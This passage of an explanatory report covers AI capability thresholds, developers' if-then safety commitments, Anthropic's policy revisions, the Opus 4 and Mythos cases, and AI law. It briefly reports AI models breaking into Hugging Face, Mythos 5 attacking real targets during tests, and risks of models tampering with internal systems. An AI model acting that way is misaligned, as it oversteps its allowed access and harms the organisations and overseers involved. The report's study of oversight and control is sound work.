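|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 18 | 1 |
| High | 6 | 4.5 | 4 |

The high threshold produces 13.5 fewer false alarms but misses three more dangerous models. It is the better choice only if a missed warning is less than 4.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

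Frequent false alarms also make people stop taking alarms seriously. Bova and colleagues leave false alarms out of their mathematical model, but they describe how a developer under deadline pressure may dismiss a real warning as false and then look for evidence to justify that decision. The low threshold in the example would make this more tempting, since two out of three alarms would be false.

A second, more thorough test can remove many of the false alarms. METR's template starts with benchmarks that are easy to run, sets their thresholds well below the scores of human experts, and requires intensive tests only if a model exceeds those thresholds. The buffer has to include the time for the second test. If that test took a month, the 71-hour threshold in the earlier example would fall to 58 hours.

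Developers also have to decide which figure to compare with the threshold when a result is uncertain. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but its 95% confidence interval reached 66 hours. With a warning threshold of 35 hours, only the upper end would have triggered a warning in February 2026. On a steady trend, acting on the upper end would have meant preparing about five and a half months before the central estimate reached 35 hours. Preparing that early is a small burden compared with being late, and it gives developers a reason to fund more precise tests. They should choose which figure to use before they see the result, because a company with a launch date will find it easy to prefer the lower one.

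## What developers and governments do when a threshold is crossed

When a test result crosses a threshold, a developer can test further, add safeguards, tighten security, restrict the release, delay it or stop training. The right response depends on who could do the harm and when it could begin.

| Response | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More tests | The result may be a false alarm | The model may stay in use in the meantime |
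| Filters and monitoring | Outsiders might misuse the model | Some people find ways around them |
| Tighter security | Somebody might steal the weights | It does little about people with legitimate access |
| Restricted release | Defenders need the ability before attackers get it | Another company may release a similar model |
| Delay | Safeguards are nearly ready | The company's own staff may keep using the model |
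| Halt to training | The danger begins before release | It is expensive, and competitors may continue |

Filters work much better when the company also monitors accounts for repeated attempts. If a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. If the company closes the account after three blocked requests, that chance falls to 14%, though the person could raise it by opening another account.

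Filters do almost nothing about self-improvement, because the people using the model are the company's own researchers. The useful responses to this risk are to limit what the model may do inside the company or to stop training its successor. Companies rarely stop training, but after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused many training runs until their environments met its strictest security standard.

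### If-then commitments

A company that waits for the evaluation result before deciding how to respond will decide under pressure from customers, investors and a launch date. An if-then commitment is meant to avoid this. The developer promises in advance to have certain safeguards in place, or to stop, if a model reaches a certain level of ability.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet say which safeguards models at those levels would need. It hoped that the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards in time, that competitors would copy it, and that a crossed threshold would persuade governments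 to act.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting a framework like its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks.

### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

In the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic still promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to pause.

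The first version of Anthropic's promise, in 2023, made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

Anthropic also had trouble following its policy exactly. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that during the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and did not design the tests in one domain to establish the required safety buffer. It judged that none of this had created much risk. The lapses were small, but the buffer was the part of the policy meant to make the warning early.

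Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company's policy required it to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one for AI research.

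Version 3.0 made other large changes:

- Anthropic no longer implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.
- It stopped specifying safeguards for levels of ability beyond the next one.
- Security strong enough to stop most theft by states became a recommendation to the whole industry instead of a commitment by Anthropic.
- Nuclear and radiological weapons disappeared from the policy, and so did hacking, which had been under assessment without a formal threshold.

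The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public but non-binding goals, and risk reports every three to six months that also cover some models it uses only internally.

One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, for example, high scores on the quick tests no longer showed whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic took precautions in such cases, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to do the same. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest of its security levels as "currently not possible".

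Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its influence on safety. Williams and Freund report another of the company's reasons, which is that when crossing a threshold has burdensome consequences, a company has an incentive not to admit that it has crossed it.

### What the critics say

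Mowshowitz's most serious objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that the new policy doesn't require anything to happen before a release. Anthropic may release a model even if a risk report concludes that the danger is high. The old policy named safeguards, but the new one mostly calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and Anthropic judges that argument itself. Mowshowitz points out that a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. Preparations for a pause may also lapse once nobody expects to need them.

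Some evidence suggests that the company can judge too leniently. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the first report under the new policy, in which the company concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they think it is better to be honest about that than to leave a promise in place and then use the exception. They also value the information about internal models, which no other frontier company published in a structured way. But they worry that other companies will cite Anthropic as a reason to weaken their own frameworks, without adding any transparency.

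The competition argument is plausible, but every company can use it. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would hardly reduce the total risk, and so all five stay on the market. Anthropic's policy partly accounts for this problem. If the company relies heavily on such an argument, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trust helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company.

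On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy. The updates since February have been smaller. Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause, and gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. In July it also narrowed the threshold for AI research, so that it does not count as crossed if AI contributes a great deal but only keeps overall progress at a constant pace.

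### Anthropic declares a threshold met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research under the new policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

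Basing the decision on expectations makes sense for an early warning, because measured progress lags behind the research that produces it. On 26 October Anthropic told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. The filing did not give the expected size or date of the acceleration, and Anthropic had redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

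At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do several things:

- record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats from staff or from AI systems
- complete ambitious research projects on security
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- become better at finding holes in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish the results, with at least one outside review.

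None of these measures requires the company to slow down. Mowshowitz argues that they guard against theft, misuse and known bad behaviour, but not against the central danger, which is that models improve too quickly for anyone to keep control.

Some of the measures may also be late. According to Mowshowitz, the first roadmap set targets of 1 January 2027 for better searches for holes and progress towards complete records, and 1 July 2027 for a broad improvement in security. Anthropic had expected that automated research might arrive as early as the beginning of 2027, but it declared the threshold met seven weeks before the first target date and almost eight months before the second.

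In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument for safety. It will also delay if every competitor that will soon have such a model can show strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker. Mowshowitz notes that the policy doesn't cover the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards. With several companies near the frontier, Anthropic could easily conclude that neither promise applies.

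The declaration is still some evidence in favor of the policy's defenders. In August, Mowshowitz expected that a company whose model technically crossed a threshold, in a way that seemed harmless, would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic had rewritten this threshold in July, but four months later it said it had met the new version. A company may find it easier to admit crossing a threshold when the admission does not force it to pause, but the warning then has much less effect. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, and the company said only that it was still "evaluating the implications".

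### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's April 2025 framework is closer to the original if-then form. When a model reaches the High level in a tracked category, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

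Before Google makes a model that has reached a danger level generally available, one of its own governance bodies must find the model's safety case adequate. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google wrote that some measures were recommendations to the whole industry, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Google had therefore already stated the condition that Anthropic made explicit in its version 3.0, and OpenAI had already included a narrower form of it.

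All three companies thus have a reason to act on a warning, but each can relax its safeguards if a competitor does not act. These exceptions are dangerous together, because one company that relaxes its safeguards gives the others a justification for relaxing theirs.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released two models on the same day, with different safeguards based on its test results. Claude Sonnet 4 got the basic ASL-2 safeguards, and the more capable Claude Opus 4 got the stricter ASL-3 ones.

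In one of the tests, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic reported in the models' system card that those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The company concluded that it could no longer rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training. It had not determined that the threshold was crossed, but it acted as if it had been.

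Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It also monitored for jailbreaks and introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

The company could do this without a long delay because it had started early, publishing its plan for these safeguards in October 2024, seven months before the release. This is probably the clearest example of an early warning working as intended, because the test result was uncertain but the company had already decided how to treat uncertainty and had the safeguards ready.

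Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic changed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. It argued that only a few employees could steal the model and that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past the filters. That may be right, but changing the standard just before the company first had to meet it makes the commitment look weaker.

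The safeguards also had a large gap. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. Contractors are less likely than anonymous users to be looking for a weapon. But the case for releasing the model depended on the classifiers, and testing them would not have revealed where the company had failed to switch them on.

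Anthropic's precaution did not settle whether its model was dangerous or produce the wider agreement the company had hoped for. Some companies adopted similar classifiers, and OpenAI took its own precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. Uncertainty about the danger was enough reason for Anthropic to act, but it did not persuade governments to require the same of every company.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a release to defenders first

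In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The UK AI Security Institute later found that it could carry out simulated attacks on weakly defended networks from start to finish.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Unlike filters, a restricted release lets defenders use the model's full ability. Anthropic also gave up revenue from other customers, so this decision is stronger evidence than the Opus 4 decision that a test result can change what a company does.

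No threshold required Anthropic to restrict the model. Version 3.0 of its policy had dropped hacking about six weeks earlier. Defenders of the new policy can fairly say that the company acted responsibly without a rule. But the company is also free to release its next model without restrictions, and outsiders have no published standard for judging either decision.

The restriction gave defenders little time. By May, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well as the restricted model on AISI's hardest hacking tasks. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected users. Nine weeks is long enough to fix some of the worst flaws but not to update all the hospitals, factories and phones that run the affected software.

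Restricting who could use the model also did nothing to prevent accidents during testing and internal use. In July, Mythos 5 attacked real targets during AISI's tests. The following month, Anthropic cited recent incidents when it raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" for its models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). By then, Anthropic's researchers were relying heavily on a more capable unreleased model.

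### What law and agreement require

| Rule | Status | Main duty | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Similar, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | No, but the state can seek fines |
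| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act is binding and the Code is a voluntary way to comply | Evaluate severe risks, reduce them and report to the EU's AI Office | Yes, within the EU |
| US hacking tests | Voluntary since August 2026 | Let the government test a model before release | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary since September 2026 | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | No |

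California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, summarise the results when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state their assessments of risks from internal use. It does not specify which dangerous capabilities they must test for or what score is too high. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, the law relies on companies' expertise to design the safeguards and is meant to produce evidence for later rules. Illinois has followed California's example.

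The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash in October, so the maximum fine would be less than 0.001% of that. Public embarrassment is probably a stronger incentive to comply. The penalty also gives companies a reason to word their frameworks loosely, since vague commitments are hard to violate. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

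The New York legislature's original RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version negotiated with the governor dropped that ban and moved much closer to California's law.

The European rules go furthest. Under the Code of Practice, a company decides in advance which level of risk it will accept, tests the model against that level, and does not proceed if the risk exceeds it. A company that does not sign the Code must comply with the AI Act another way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

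The American federal rules are narrower. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the August framework, which followed an executive order of 2 June, covers only cyberattack ability. A model that could help with a pandemic or automate AI research might therefore go through every federal test without setting off a warning.

The White House accord of 29 September is broader but also voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could find that a company has ignored its own threshold, but the accord does not give the auditor power to block a release.

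### Who can stop a deployment

In most cases, the people who can stop a deployment work for the company that wants to deploy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have the final say on a risk report and any resulting release. The board and the trust get a veto only when the argument rests heavily on competitors' actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's listing documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

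At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, while a safety committee of the board can delay a release. Outside evaluators such as METR and AISI can publish criticism or refuse to endorse a company's conclusions, but they have no veto.

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can stop a model quickly even without an AI safety law. Days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic took both models offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

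On 26 June the government let some American companies use Mythos again, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by 1 July the government was lifting the controls on both models. The episode lasted less than three weeks.

Export controls are a poor substitute for a rule about dangerous capabilities. They restrict who may use a technology, so they do little about a model that endangers people during testing or internal use. The government had not announced in advance which result would trigger an order or what a company had to do to have it lifted, so developers could not prepare for one. Nor could the public tell whether a similar model from another company would be treated the same way.

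Some of the pressure for a clearer rule now comes from Anthropic, which the rule would bind. In November, its head called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz concludes from the listing documents that the company will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too.
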